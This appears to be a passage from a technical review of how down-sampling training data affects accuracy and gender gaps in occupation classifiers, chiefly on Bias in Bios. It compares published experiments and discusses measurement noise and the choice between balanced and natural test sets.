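Summing absolute gaps makes the noise worse, because random errors in either direction count as bias. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, showed that common summaries of performance differences between groups are too high on average, especially when some groups are small. The same reasoning applies to gender gaps summed over occupations. If a classifier had a true positive rate of 0.8 for both women and men in each of 28 occupations, testing it on 50 women and 50 men per occupation would give an expected sum of about 1.8, even though the true sum is zero.

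A researcher can correct a squared gap by subtracting an estimate of the squared standard error, because the expected square of a measured gap is the true gap squared plus the squared standard error. Confidence intervals need a further correction. In simulations by Lum and colleagues, ordinary 95% intervals from resampling the test data contained the true variance between groups at most 15.4% of the time, while their corrected intervals did so at least 93% of the time. When they applied the correction to a classifier that predicts high incomes, apparent differences in TPR by race and age were no longer distinguishable from zero.

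Jourdan, Risser and colleagues (2023), in *Are fairness metric scores enough to assess discrimination biases in machine learning?*, measured the instability on Bias in Bios. They drew 50 samples at each of four sizes, from 10,000 to 120,000 biographies, and kept the share of each gender in each occupation the same. They trained a DistilBERT model on 70% of each sample and tested it on the rest. Most of the small samples gave a TPR gap against female surgeons, but some gave a gap in their favour. Precision gaps varied even more. At the smallest size, the models labelled about 41 people in the test data as surgeons, compared with 903 at the largest.

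Because the training sets shrank along with the test sets, some of this variation comes from differences between the models. For small samples, Jourdan and colleagues recommend a simpler measure, the difference between the shares of women and men whom the model labels as surgeons. This measure varied least, but it has a much smaller range because surgeons are under 4% of the dataset. It also measures whether the model's predictions are independent of gender, rather than whether its errors differ by gender.

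Very small cells cause problems that a standard error does not capture. TPR moves in large steps, as with the female rappers in the validation data, and if the classifier labels no woman as a rapper, precision for women is undefined (zero divided by zero). Briscoe, Kepler and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Accountability in Small Data*, show that these jumps and undefined values can make comparisons between groups of different sizes misleading. They propose comparing the small group's score with the range of scores that the larger group would produce if it were equally small.

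Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, use statistical tests, with a different one for small groups, instead of comparing every gap with one fixed threshold. Some groups are too small for any test. For example, when a model rejects 90% of all applicants, even a group whose members are all rejected needs at least 35 members for this to be statistically significant evidence of a disadvantage.

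### Balanced or natural test data

Orgad and Belinkov prefer balanced test sets because they think test data for measuring a model's bias should itself be as unbiased as possible. The precision example supports them, since the original test set produced a gap of 33 points for a classifier that treated women and men identically. But the score also depends on how the test set is balanced. Their two balanced sets gave sufficiency scores of 9.15 and 0.74, so a researcher would still have to justify a particular mix of occupations.

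Balancing the genders within each label can also make a useless model look good. *Addressing Missing Sources with Adversarial Support-Matching* (2022) describes this problem for the Adult dataset, where the task is to predict whether someone has a high income. On such a test set, a model that gave everyone the same answer scored as perfectly fair. It was also about as accurate as ordinary models, because that answer was correct for most people. The paper's remedy was joint balancing, which lowered that model's accuracy to 50%.

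The choice of test set also affects whether fairness appears to reduce accuracy. On the 2,000 invented biographies, guessing from gender alone is 90% accurate before balancing and 50% accurate after. In *FairFlow*, Tokpo and Calders (2024) trained classifiers on biographies in which women made up only 12% of one of two occupation groups. They tested them on data with equal numbers for every combination of gender and occupation group, where they expected fairer models to be more accurate. Adding gender-swapped copies of the training texts raised accuracy from 91.2% to as much as 93.0%. The same change might have lowered accuracy on test data as skewed as the training data, where gender is a useful clue.

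The argument for testing on natural proportions is that users will encounter them. A recruiter searching for surgeons wants to know how many of the women on the resulting list are surgeons, and a balanced test set gives the wrong figure if few of the women searched are surgeons. In *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make this objection to studies that reported promising fairness results for large language models predicting outcomes such as income or loan default, using test sets balanced by group and label. They found that balancing improved fairness scores by 36.2% to 138.4% compared with realistic test data, and they warn that such gains may not carry over to real use. The changed proportions may not fully explain the improvement. Two of the three fairness measures compare error rates among people with the same true label, which random balancing should not change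 on average. Both use absolute differences, so noise from small group-and-label subsets in the realistic data could have made those scores look worse.

Barocas, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems*, tie the choice of test data to the purpose of the test. A test meant to give conclusive evidence about future users needs roughly balanced groups with enough people in each. Data that reflects the people who will use a system can show the disparities they will face, but it may not reveal the causes, because gender may be correlated with other things that affect performance. A dataset's original proportions may also differ from those of the system's future users. Bias in Bios reflects who has an English biography on the web, and the applicants to a particular hospital could be quite different.

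### Getting both scores from one test set

Reporting both scores helps separate the effect of the population from that of the classifier. If a precision gap disappears on balanced data, as it nearly does in the surgeon example, the original gap came from the different numbers of women and men in the occupation. If the gap remains or changes sign, the classifier makes different errors for the two genders.

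Getting the balanced score does not require removing anyone. A researcher can estimate from the full test set how often the classifier gives each answer to people in each cell, then calculate what precision would be with any chosen mix of occupations:

$$\mathrm{Precision}^{w}_{g,y} = \frac{w_{g,y}\,\mathrm{TPR}_{g,y}}{\sum_{y'} w_{g,y'}\,P(\hat{Y}=y \mid Y=y',\,G=g)}.$$

Here $w_{g,y}$ is the share of gender $g$ that the researcher assigns to occupation $y$. Using the shares in the test data reproduces the original precision, while using the same shares for women and men gives a balanced precision. Using a hospital's own figures gives an estimate for its applicants. Estimates for small cells remain as uncertain as before.

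## What down-sampling does to accuracy

Down-sampling shrinks the training data, which usually makes a model less accurate, and changes its proportions, which can help or hurt depending on the test set. Accuracy is the average of the true positive rates in all the cells, with each cell counted according to its size in the test data:

$$\mathrm{Accuracy} = \sum_{y,g} q_{y,g}\,\mathrm{TPR}_{g,y},$$

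where $q_{y,g}$ is the share of the test texts that have label $y$ and gender $g$. The invented classifier of nurses and surgeons recognises 95% of the female nurses and 90% of the male surgeons, but only 70% of the male nurses and 60% of the female surgeons. Suppose that after within-label balancing it recognised 82% of the people in every cell. On the original test data its accuracy would fall from 89.8% to 82%, because most people there belong to the two cells that got worse. On test data with equal cells it would rise from 78.8% to 82%.

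According to *Controllable Pareto Trade-off between Fairness and Accuracy* (2025), imbalanced training data makes a model less fair on Bias in Bios and on Jigsaw, a collection of online comments, but can sometimes make it more accurate.

### Three targets on Bias in Bios

Han, Baldwin and Cohn compared the three balancing targets by training a classifier on top of a fixed BERT encoder. They tested on a random quarter of the dataset, which had roughly the same imbalance as the original training data. The gap below is the root mean square of the TPR gaps, in percentage points.

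| Target | Accuracy (%) | TPR gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.3 | 16.0 |
| Overall balancing | 82.1 | 15.9 |
| Within-label balancing | 79.4 | 9.7 |
| Joint balancing | 66.1 | 10.9 |

Overall balancing made almost no difference to accuracy, because women already make up 46% of the dataset. It removes about one man in seven from every occupation. The odds that a nurse is a woman are still 57 times the odds that a surgeon is, so gender remains as good a clue to occupation as it was.

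Within-label balancing reduced the gap by 6.3 points and accuracy by 2.9 points. The accuracy loss is modest for a model trained on 14% of the biographies.

Joint balancing did worse than within-label balancing on both measures. It kept only 2% of the biographies and changed the mix of occupations. Professors are about 30% of the test set but under 4% of a training set with 28 equal occupations, so the model learns to answer "professor" too rarely. When Han, Baldwin and Cohn kept all the data and gave every cell the same total weight, accuracy was 74.7% and the gap was 7.4. The new proportions may therefore account for about 7.6 of the 16.2 points of lost accuracy, and the missing data for the other 8.6. This split is rough because the two models had different settings, but the comparison suggests that equal cells can narrow the gap well if enough data remains.

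To rank the methods, they combined accuracy $A$ and the gap into one number, the "distance to the optimum", using the best value of each that any compared method achieved:

$$\mathrm{DTO} = \sqrt{\left(1-\frac{A}{A_{\max}}\right)^2 + \left(1-\frac{1-\mathrm{Gap}}{1-\mathrm{Gap}_{\min}}\right)^2}.$$

On a score that combines accuracy and fairness, where lower is better, within-label balancing gets 0.043, no balancing 0.093 and joint balancing 0.200. This ranking depends on a value judgement, because the formula weights a 1% relative loss of accuracy the same as a 1% relative loss of fairness.

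Training on less data is also faster. The standard model took 16 minutes to train. In the paper's main results, the balanced model took 0.7 of that time, but in the appendix, down-sampling took 0.3, or about five minutes. The appendix figure is probably correct for down-sampling alone, because 0.7 is close to the average of the times for down-sampling and reweighting. The times for the paper's other dataset follow the same pattern.

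That dataset has 100,000 training tweets, and the groups are dialects instead of genders. Each tweet is happy or sad, and its language resembles either African American or Standard American English. In the training data, 80% of the happy tweets are in African American English and 80% of the sad ones are in Standard American English. Down-sampling to equal numbers of each combination of dialect and sentiment removes 60% of the tweets, yet accuracy rose slightly, from 71.6% to 71.9%, and the gap fell from 31.0 to 23.2. A mild imbalance in the opposite direction gave 71.7% accuracy and a gap of 11.8, but Han, Baldwin and Cohn chose that setting by its test results, so it may do less well on new data.

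### An experiment with no loss of accuracy

Orgad and colleagues also balanced the genders within each occupation of Bias in Bios, but found no loss of accuracy. They fine-tuned RoBERTa with ten random seeds, each with a new split of the data. Average accuracy was 86.1% both with and without down-sampling. The results varied little between seeds, so a true loss of more than about half a point is unlikely on their test data. In a second experiment, they froze the encoder and trained only the classification layer, with five seeds. Down-sampling raised accuracy from 82.4% to 83.1%, a statistically significant gain.

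| | Han, Baldwin and Cohn | Orgad and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder | BERT, fixed | RoBERTa, fine-tuned or frozen |
| Classifier on top | Two hidden layers | One linear layer |
| Test set | Original gender proportions | Equal numbers of women and men in each occupation |
| Rule for choosing the balanced model | Smallest gap above an accuracy threshold | Highest validation accuracy |
| Change in accuracy (points) | −2.9 | 0 fine-tuned, +0.7 frozen |

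Part of the difference comes from the test sets. In the full dataset, about 63% of people belong to the majority gender in their occupation. If balancing lowered the true positive rate of the majority gender by three points and raised that of the minority gender by three, accuracy would stay the same on a gender-balanced test set but fall by about 0.8 points on one with the original proportions. This estimate is crude, because the gaps do not shrink equally in every occupation, but it leaves about two points unexplained.

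The amount of remaining data probably matters more. Orgad and colleagues say their method ensures equal numbers of men and women per profession. That fits within-label truncation, which leaves about five times as many biographies as the variant that Han, Baldwin and Cohn seem to have used. If Orgad and colleagues truncated the test set in the same way, the down-sampled model also had the advantage of training on the test set's mix of occupations, unlike the model trained on the original data. This could explain why down-sampling even raised accuracy with the frozen encoder.

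Part of the 2.9 points may also come from tuning. Han, Baldwin and Cohn set the accuracy threshold for their balanced models up to two points below the best baseline, whereas Orgad and colleagues kept the version of each model that was most accurate on validation data.

A fixed encoder is the least convincing explanation, since down-sampling raised accuracy with a frozen RoBERTa. The classifier on top could still play a role, because larger classifiers generally need more examples. Han, Baldwin and Cohn trained one with about 330,000 parameters, compared with about 21,500 for a single linear layer.

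### Why removing data can help the worst-served group

Some researchers report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy in the cell where it is lowest. In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) compared ways of raising it on four datasets. The tasks are to tell whether a celebrity in a photograph has blond hair (CelebA), whether a bird pictured on one of several backgrounds is a water bird or a land bird (Waterbirds), whether one sentence contradicts another, follows from it or does neither (MultiNLI), and whether an online comment is toxic (CivilComments). Each dataset has a feature that is correlated with the label, such as gender in CelebA, where 24% of the women but only 2% of the men are blond.

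| Worst-group accuracy (%) | No balancing | Equal labels only | Equal cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 79.7 | 79.9 | 85.6 |
| Waterbirds | 85.5 | 82.4 | 89.1 |
| MultiNLI | 67.6 | 64.9 | 68.9 |
| CivilComments | 61.3 | 51.2 | 71.8 |
| Average | 73.5 | 69.6 | 78.8 |

Down-sampling to equal cells improved the average by 5.3 points and cut the median training time per pass through the data from 39 minutes to 5. Equalising only the labels lowered the average, and Idrissi and colleagues suggest that random removal may discard too many examples from the smallest cells. The counts fit this explanation. In Waterbirds, cutting the larger class to the size of the smaller one leaves only about 56 of the 184 birds in the larger class's smaller cell, and worst-group accuracy fell. In CelebA, the smallest cell, blond men, is in the smaller class, so all its examples remain, and accuracy hardly changed.

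Making the cells equal in size gained only 1.3 points on MultiNLI. The dataset's misleading feature is a negation word such as "no" or "never", which makes a contradiction more likely but appears in only 7% of the sentence pairs. A model must learn other features to do well on the rest, so removing the shortcut gains little. Equalizing the cells also leaves just 4% of the data, and Idrissi and colleagues think this loss cancelled the gain. Down-sampling should therefore help most when the shortcut is available in most of the data, as gender is in unscrubbed biographies, which are full of pronouns.

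These results explain when removing data helps, but not why a model can learn more from a subset than from the whole. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022) traces the effect to the position of the decision boundary, the line at which a classifier switches from one label to the other. The paper analyses maximum-margin classifiers, which place the boundary as far as possible from the nearest training examples of either label. Ordinary training of a linear classifier approaches this solution when a boundary can separate the training data perfectly.

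With one feature, the boundary is simply the midpoint between the highest example of the lower label and the lowest example of the higher label:

$$b = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\max_{i:\,y_i=-1} x_i + \min_{i:\,y_i=+1} x_i\right).$$

Suppose the lower label has 10,000 examples centred on −3.5 and the higher label has 100 centred on +3.5, both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The fairest boundary is 0. But a larger sample has more extreme values on average. The expected maximum is 3.85 standard deviations above the centre for 10,000 examples and 2.51 for 100. The larger label therefore extends up to about 0.35 and the smaller one down to 0.99, which puts the boundary halfway between them, at 0.67. Cutting the larger label to 100 examples moves the boundary back to about 0.

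| Training data | Boundary | Error, smaller label | Error, larger label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 and 100 | 0.67 | 0.23% | 0.0015% |
| 100 and 100 | 0 | 0.023% | 0.023% |

The error on the smaller label falls by a factor of ten. But if the test data were as imbalanced as the original training data, overall error would rise from about 0.004% to 0.023%. Reweighting cannot move the boundary between the labels, because that boundary depends only on where the nearest examples lie, not on their weights. Idrissi and colleagues point out that reweighting has an effect in such cases only with some regularisation, a limit on how closely the model fits the data.

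The benefit of down-sampling depends on the extremes continuing to spread as the sample grows. It disappears if the values are spread evenly between fixed limits, because a hundred draws already come close to both ends and another 9,900 barely extend the range. The paper's abstract misleadingly attributes the benefit to "heavy tails". The theorems concern distributions such as the normal, whose tails the paper calls light.

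When the labels are equal in number but the groups formed by label and gender are not, the decision boundary tilts instead of shifting. Suppose each biography has two features, one for clinical content and one for gendered wording. The 900 female nurses and 900 male surgeons spread further than the 100 male nurses and 100 female surgeons, so the widest gap between nurses and surgeons runs partly along the gender feature. Chaudhuri and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the classifier comes to rely on such a feature and that balancing the groups lowers its error on the worst-performing group.

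They also retrained the last layer of image classifiers on balanced data. Worst-group accuracy rose from 63% to 88% on Waterbirds and from 36% to 83% on CelebA. Average accuracy rose from 89% to 93% on Waterbirds but fell from 95% to 91% on CelebA. The 47-point gain on CelebA is far larger than the six points that Idrissi and colleagues found, mostly because Idrissi and colleagues started with a much better unbalanced model, whose settings they had chosen by worst-group accuracy on validation data. When they chose settings by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy across the four datasets dropped by 15.6 points without balancing and by 10.4 with equal cells. Tuning for worst-group accuracy can thus achieve some of what down-sampling does, but it still requires group labels for the validation data.

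The theory requires a model that can fit its training data perfectly. A fine-tuned language model often can, but a small classifier on a fixed encoder probably cannot do so with 257,000 biographies. A simpler explanation for such a classifier, which Orgad and colleagues also give, is that gender no longer predicts occupation in balanced data, so the model is less likely to learn the link.

### Small datasets

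With only a few thousand texts, the loss of data should matter more. Lindau and Nilsson (2024), in *Detecting Gender Bias in Course Evaluations*, trained classifiers to guess the gender of a course's examiner from students' comments at a Swedish university. Here gender is itself the label, so balancing the genders also balances the labels. Down-sampling cut the training data from 2,080 texts to 654 for courses in Swedish and from 1,538 to 542 for courses in English. The scores they report for logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, imply these results:

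| | Swedish, all data | Swedish, down-sampled | English, all data | English, down-sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men recognised | 385 of 438 | 277 of 438 | 259 of 308 | 187 of 308 |
| Women recognised | 16 of 83 | 42 of 83 | 34 of 77 | 53 of 77 |
| Accuracy | 77.0% | 61.2% | 76.1% | 62.3% |
| Average of the two rates | 53.6% | 56.9% | 64.1% | 64.8% |

Accuracy fell by 14 to 16 points after down-sampling removed two thirds of the training data, but the fall comes from the test sets' proportions and not from the smaller training set. More than 80% of the Swedish test examples and 80% of the English ones concern men, so a classifier that always answers "male" would beat all four models. The average of the accuracy for men and the accuracy for women, which is what accuracy would be on a gender-balanced test set, rose slightly in both languages. With one random split and about 80 women in each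 test set, these small increases could be due to chance.

Sometimes a category is too small for down-sampling. *A Study on Bias Detection and Classification in Natural Language Processing* (Evans, Moniz and Coheur, 2024) combined datasets of hateful and biased text and sorted the texts by the kind of group under attack. The largest combination had 202,140 texts, but only 23 concerned age. Equalising all 11 categories would have left 253 texts, and Evans and colleagues rejected the idea because it "would sabotage our performance". Even with the imbalance kept, their models never classified a text about age correctly, and they eventually ran further tests without that category. The next smallest had 528 texts, so equalising the remaining 10 categories would have left 5,280.

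### A larger language model

Fonseca, Prenassi and colleagues (2025), in *Instance-Selection-Inspired Undersampling Strategies for Bias Reduction in Small and Large Language Models*, tested down-sampling on Llama 3.1, a 2024 language model with eight billion parameters. They fine-tuned it on 13 sentiment datasets, ranging from 752 texts to 1.3 million. They balanced the two sentiment labels rather than genders, so their results are relevant to how removing data affects accuracy but not to gender bias.

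Their two methods also differ from ordinary down-sampling. Both remove texts from the larger label at random, but are more likely to remove those that seem redundant, either because they are easy for a simple classifier or because they closely resemble other texts with the same label. Neither method removes more than half of the data, because earlier work had found losses beyond that point. Within-label balancing in Han, Baldwin and Cohn's experiment removed far more than half.

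Fonseca and colleagues found no statistically significant loss in macro-F1 on any dataset. Macro-F1 is a score that combines precision and true positive rate and counts both labels equally. On the largest dataset, one of the two methods raised macro-F1 from 84.0 to 93.4. The average difference in true positive rate between the two labels fell from 0.151 to 0.066 with one method and to 0.068 with the other, and the whole process ran about 1.6 times as fast.

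For the smallest datasets, the lack of a significant loss is weak evidence that down-sampling did no harm, because the margins of error were several points wide. On the three datasets with fewer than 1,000 texts, macro-F1 fell by roughly three to five points with both methods. On the three with more than 30,000, it never fell by more than one point. A large language model therefore seems to lose little accuracy when half of a large dataset is removed, but it may lose more when a small dataset is cut.

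## What down-sampling does to gaps between genders

In most experiments on Bias in Bios, within-label balancing narrows the gaps between women and men. In two others, the gaps stay almost the same, although the method of removing biographies is much the same.

### Why balancing should narrow the gaps

In unbalanced data, gender is useful evidence about a person's occupation, so a model that fits the data well will use it. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* gives a formula for how much it matters. For a biography with content $x$ about a person of gender $g$, and only two possible labels,

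$$\log\frac{P(\text{nurse}\mid x,g)}{P(\text{surgeon}\mid x,g)} = \log\frac{P(\text{nurse}\mid x)}{P(\text{surgeon}\mid x)} + \lambda(g), \qquad \lambda(g) = \log\frac{P(g\mid \text{nurse})}{P(g\mid \text{surgeon})}.$$

The term $\lambda(g)$ is what gender adds to the evidence from the content. In the 2,000 invented biographies, women are 90% of the nurses and 10% of the surgeons, so gender multiplies the odds of "surgeon" by nine for a man and divides them by nine for a woman. If the content alone makes "surgeon" 80% likely, a model that has learned these proportions gives a probability of 97% for a man and 31% for a woman, so it labels the woman a nurse.

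After within-label balancing, women make up half of each occupation, so $\lambda(g)$ is zero and the probability is 80% for both people. A model that still used gender would fit the training data worse than one that ignored it.

The formula makes the doubtful assumption that biographies of women and men in the same occupation have the same kind of content, apart from gender words. If female surgeons worked in family clinics more often than male surgeons, for example, their biographies would look more like those of other physicians, and even a model that ignored gender would recognise fewer of them as surgeons. Removing male surgeons from the training data would not change the content of the women's biographies.

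Chen, Ji and Evans (2024), in *Addressing Both Statistical and Causal Gender Fairness in NLP Models*, found evidence of such differences. They trained a bag-of-words classifier on Bias in Bios and then set its weights for explicit gender words to zero, so that exchanging "he" for "she" could no longer affect a prediction. Most occupations still had a gap in true positive rate (TPR) between women and men. They also exchanged the gender words in test biographies for two ordinary fine-tuned language models. In nearly all occupations, this changed the TPR by less than the gap between women's and men's original biographies. For one of the models, the two measures had opposite signs in a few occupations, such as DJ and pastor.

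A method can therefore do well on one of these measures and poorly on the other. Chen and colleagues tested under-sampling, oversampling and reweighting, and found that such methods work best at reducing gaps between real women and men. They do not necessarily make a model less sensitive to swapped gender words.

### Smaller gaps and a much weaker link to stereotypes

Orgad and colleagues, whose down-sampled RoBERTa model lost no accuracy, report the most detailed figures. They kept pronouns and other gender words in the biographies and used a gender-balanced test set. The table gives averages over several seeds, and all the reductions are statistically significant.

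| Measure | Fine-tuned, original data | Fine-tuned, down-sampled | Frozen encoder, original data | Frozen encoder, down-sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPR gap, gap-share correlation | 0.76 | 0.32 | 0.84 | 0.16 |
| TPR gap, sum | 2.39 | 1.60 | 3.09 | 1.62 |
| FPR gap, gap-share correlation | 0.59 | 0.09 | 0.60 | 0.07 |
| FPR gap, sum | 0.075 | 0.030 | 0.087 | 0.027 |
| Separation | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.20 |
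| Sufficiency | 9.45 | 1.22 | 12.02 | 1.48 |

In the fine-tuned model, the average TPR gap per occupation fell by a third, from 8.5 percentage points to 5.7, and the gap-share correlation fell by more than half. The model still recognised women and men at different rates, but the differences followed the existing imbalance less closely.

To see how much each part of the gaps changed, divide them into a part that follows the share of women and a remainder:

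$$\mathrm{Gap}_y = a + b\,\pi_{F,y} + e_y.$$

If $s$ is the standard deviation of the gaps across occupations and $r$ is the gap-share correlation, the part of the gaps that follows the share of women has a standard deviation of $|r|s$, and the remainder has one of $s\sqrt{1-r^2}$. If $s$ fell by a third, as the sum did, the first part shrank by about 72% and the remainder by only 2%. For the frozen encoder, the same calculation gives 90% and 5%. These figures are rough because they combine averages over several seeds, but they fit the formula for $\lambda(g)$ well. Balancing removes the reward for linking gender to occupation but does little to reduce other differences.

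Some of the remaining gap is also noise. On a balanced test set of this kind, a classifier with a true positive rate of 80% for everyone would still have an expected sum of gaps of around 0.8. The true gaps therefore probably shrank by more than the measured fall from 2.39 to 1.60.

The fall in sufficiency, which looks the most impressive, depends on the test set. In Orgad and Belinkov's experiment, an ordinary classifier's sufficiency score was almost five times as high on down-sampled test data as on the original. On test data with the original proportions, down-sampling the training data would have much less room to lower the score and might even raise it, because equal error rates do not bring equal precision.

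Precision is harder to interpret. Orgad and colleagues report that down-sampling lowered the summed precision gap from 0.015 to 0.011. Orgad and Belinkov report a sum of 3.69 for a similar classifier and test set, so the two papers almost certainly calculated it differently. Orgad and colleagues also warn that the correlation between gaps and shares depends heavily on where the shares come from. When they used shares from US employment statistics instead of the training data, some of the relationships they had found disappeared, so they consider the correlations less reliable.

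The improvement in the gaps doesn't require balanced test data, since Han, Baldwin and Cohn also found it on roughly the original proportions.

Neither of these experiments had an unbalanced control set of the same size. Leteno and colleagues used one, and their average equalized-odds difference was about three times as large with the control as with balanced data. The direction of this result is more trustworthy than its size, because the control's average of 0.42 is surprisingly high compared with the 8.5-point TPR gap in Orgad's unbalanced model. If Leteno and colleagues tested each model on the held-out 30% of its own set, noise could have inflated the control's average, because the unbalanced test set would have contained fewer people of the minority gender in each occupation.

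Leteno and colleagues consider balancing insufficient because the difference between genders remained above zero and because balancing several attributes at once soon becomes impractical.

### Two studies that found almost no change

Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, investigated whether biases in a pre-trained language model carry over to the tasks for which people fine-tune it. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on Bias in Bios and measured bias with a ratio instead of a difference:

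$$\mathrm{Ratio}_y = \frac{\mathrm{TPR}_{F,y}}{\mathrm{TPR}_{M,y}}.$$

In their model, surgeons with he/him pronouns were about 1.3 times as likely to be correctly classified as surgeons with she/her pronouns.

The pattern of bias across occupations hardly changed when biographies with the more common pronoun were removed from each occupation until the two pronouns were equally frequent. The correlation between the occupations' biases before and after was 0.94. Kendall's coefficient, which uses only the ranking of the occupations, was 0.85, so more than nine in ten pairs of occupations stayed in the same order.

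This is puzzling because their regression analysis ties bias closely to the share of women. It predicts the logarithm of the ratio from that share and from the pre-trained model's tendency to associate pronouns with occupations. Across all the pre-trained models, a ten-percentage-point increase in the share of women was associated with a ratio about 6.5% higher, while the pre-trained model's associations mattered far less.

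A variable can predict a bias without causing it. Steed and colleagues treat the share of women as a proxy for other properties of the biographies, and note that removing some biographies does not change the context in which words appear in the rest. If biographies in mostly female occupations tend to use certain language, and biographies of female surgeons use more of it than those of male surgeons, the share of women would predict the gap, but changing that share would not change the language.

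Baksi, Singh and Joshi (2024), in *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need*, repeated much of this design with BERT. They also found that bias stayed stable however much they resampled, and describe the correlation between results with and without rebalancing as perfect. They then searched BERT's word representations for words close to "he" and "she", and deleted the 75 closest that were also common in the biographies. This reduced bias in every occupation for the ordinary pre-trained model.

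The paper's abstract is misleading about these results. It states that even slight changes to how often words occur together in the fine-tuning data significantly affect bias, but the resampling experiment showed the opposite. The study is also a weak independent check because it uses the same dataset, measure and kind of scrubbed text as Steed and colleagues.

### Possible explanations for the conflict

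In an appendix, Steed and colleagues reduce the difference in pronoun counts in steps, from 0% to 100%, and plot the bias for each occupation. They report little effect at any level, even at 100%, where the genders are as equal within each occupation as in Orgad's experiment. Too little resampling therefore doesn't explain why they found little effect.

A correlation can be high even if the gaps shrank, because it does not measure their size. The 0.94 figure alone therefore does not show that the biases stayed the same size. The plots are better evidence of that.

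The regression results also suggest that the gaps did not shrink much. The coefficient for the share of women was 0.49 in the unmodified model and 0.82 in the rebalanced ones. If Steed and colleagues used the shares after rebalancing, as their definition implies, we would expect a larger coefficient if the shares moved closer together and the gaps stayed about the same. If they used the original shares, the gaps must have grown.

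Nor can smaller gaps explain why the link to the share of women weakened so much for Orgad and colleagues. Suppose that the gap-share correlation is $r$ before balancing, and that the gaps before and after have a correlation of $\rho$. The gap-share correlation after balancing cannot be lower than

$$r\rho - \sqrt{(1-r^2)(1-\rho^2)}.$$

The minimum is 0.50 when $r = 0.76$, as in Orgad's experiment, and $\rho = 0.94$, as in Steed's. Orgad and colleagues measured 0.32, so the two experiments' results differ in the pattern of the gaps as well as their size, unless the choice of measure explains the discrepancy.

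**Using a ratio rather than a difference** probably explains little. A ratio gives more weight to occupations that the model rarely recognises. For example, true positive rates of 12% and 18% have the same ratio as rates of 60% and 90%, although the differences are six and 30 points. A few difficult occupations could therefore dominate the results, but Kendall's coefficient limits the influence of extreme values, and the ratio and the difference move together for occupations that the model usually recognises. Neither paper reports both measures for the same models, so this judgement is untested.

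The most promising explanation is that some studies scrubbed their text and others did not. Steed et al. and Baksi et al. removed the pronouns before training. Orgad et al. kept them when they down-sampled, and Leteno et al. must have kept them too, since they examined their models' attention to "he" and "she".

Without pronouns, a model has much less information about gender, so balancing has less to correct. De-Arteaga and colleagues could correctly guess gender from scrubbed biographies about two thirds of the time. Suppose a model's only clue to gender is right two thirds of the time in both occupations. In the invented data, the clue multiplies or divides the odds by about 1.7 instead of nine. The biography that was 80% likely to be a surgeon's would get 87% if the clue pointed to a man and 70% if it pointed to a woman. Balancing would remove a difference of 17 percentage points, compared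 with 66 when the model knows the person's gender.

This explains why the effect would be small, but not why there is almost none. For there to be almost none, most of the remaining gap would have to come from real differences in content, which balancing leaves in place. Baksi and colleagues' results make this less certain. If gendered words such as "mother" caused the gap, balancing should have weakened their link to occupation as well. Perhaps some of the 75 deleted words also carried information about people's work, although Baksi and colleagues checked by hand that the words were related to gender.

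A direct test would mean training the same model on balanced and unbalanced data, with and without scrubbing, with everything else held fixed. None of these papers reports that experiment, so the role of scrubbing remains a conjecture.

Shorter training is another possible explanation, but it is untested. Orgad and colleagues fine-tuned for ten passes through the data. Steed and colleagues fine-tuned for three or five (the paper gives both numbers) with a learning rate a tenth as large, so their model may have had less opportunity to unlearn associations from pre-training. However, the gap can shrink even if the encoder doesn't change. When Orgad and colleagues froze the encoder, the summed TPR gap still fell by almost half, although they trained the classification layer for 300 passes.

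Steed and colleagues draw a broader conclusion, that simple changes to the fine-tuning data work only if the model is not pre-trained. Their evidence for this contrast comes from their other task, detecting toxic comments, where they removed comments that mentioned identity terms such as "gay". After the removal, the pattern of bias had a correlation of 0.93 with the original pattern in the pre-trained model, but only 0.09 in a randomly initialised model. Their conclusion is too broad for gender balancing, because removing every mention of a group is quite different from equalising two groups, and because both Orgad's and Leteno's models were pre-trained.

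The available evidence clearly shows that down-sampling can narrow gaps between genders when the biographies contain pronouns. It is unclear how much further down-sampling narrows those gaps once the pronouns are removed.

### The gender mix in data for large language models

Recent studies of larger models vary the gender mix in several ways, but few isolate its effect on gaps between genders. The closest match to the occupation experiments is *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, which covers six large language models and treats fine-tuning on balanced data as the gold standard. Its method leaves the trained model unchanged, uses another language model to rewrite each test text with a different gender, and averages the predictions. In many cases, this approached the performance of models fine-tuned on balanced data. That supports balanced data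 as a remedy for large models too, though it is not evidence for removing texts in particular.

Herbert, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Gender Bias in Emotion Recognition by Large Language Models*, tested the most extreme imbalance by fine-tuning one copy of Mistral-7B, a language model with seven billion parameters, on 200 captions about women and another on 200 captions about men. Each caption described a person in a photograph, and the model had to choose which of 26 listed emotions the person seemed to feel. The researchers then gave both copies the same 1,000 captions with all references to gender removed.

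| Emotion | Times chosen after training on women only | Times chosen after training on men only |
|---|---|---|
| Suffering | 79 | 20 |
| Surprise | 102 | 36 |
| Sympathy | 544 | 403 |
| Fear | 23 | 59 |
| Disquietment | 76 | 188 |
| Happiness | 827 | 825 |
| Anger | 20 | 17 |

The counts differed significantly for 14 of the 26 emotions, whereas chance alone would produce about one such difference at the 5% level. But something other than gender could have caused the differences, because the two training sets also showed different people in different situations. A random draw of 200 captions may contain unusually many frightened or suffering people, as Herbert and colleagues mention. Training two more copies on separate samples of women would have shown how much the results vary when gender stays the same.

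The experiment also concerns a different problem from the one in Bias in Bios. A model that sees only captions about women during fine-tuning cannot learn from them to associate different emotions with women and men. It can learn how common each emotion is in those captions and then apply the same proportions to everyone. Herbert and colleagues note that such a model may look unbiased because it gives similar answers when someone changes "woman" to "man" in a caption, yet still be unreliable for men.

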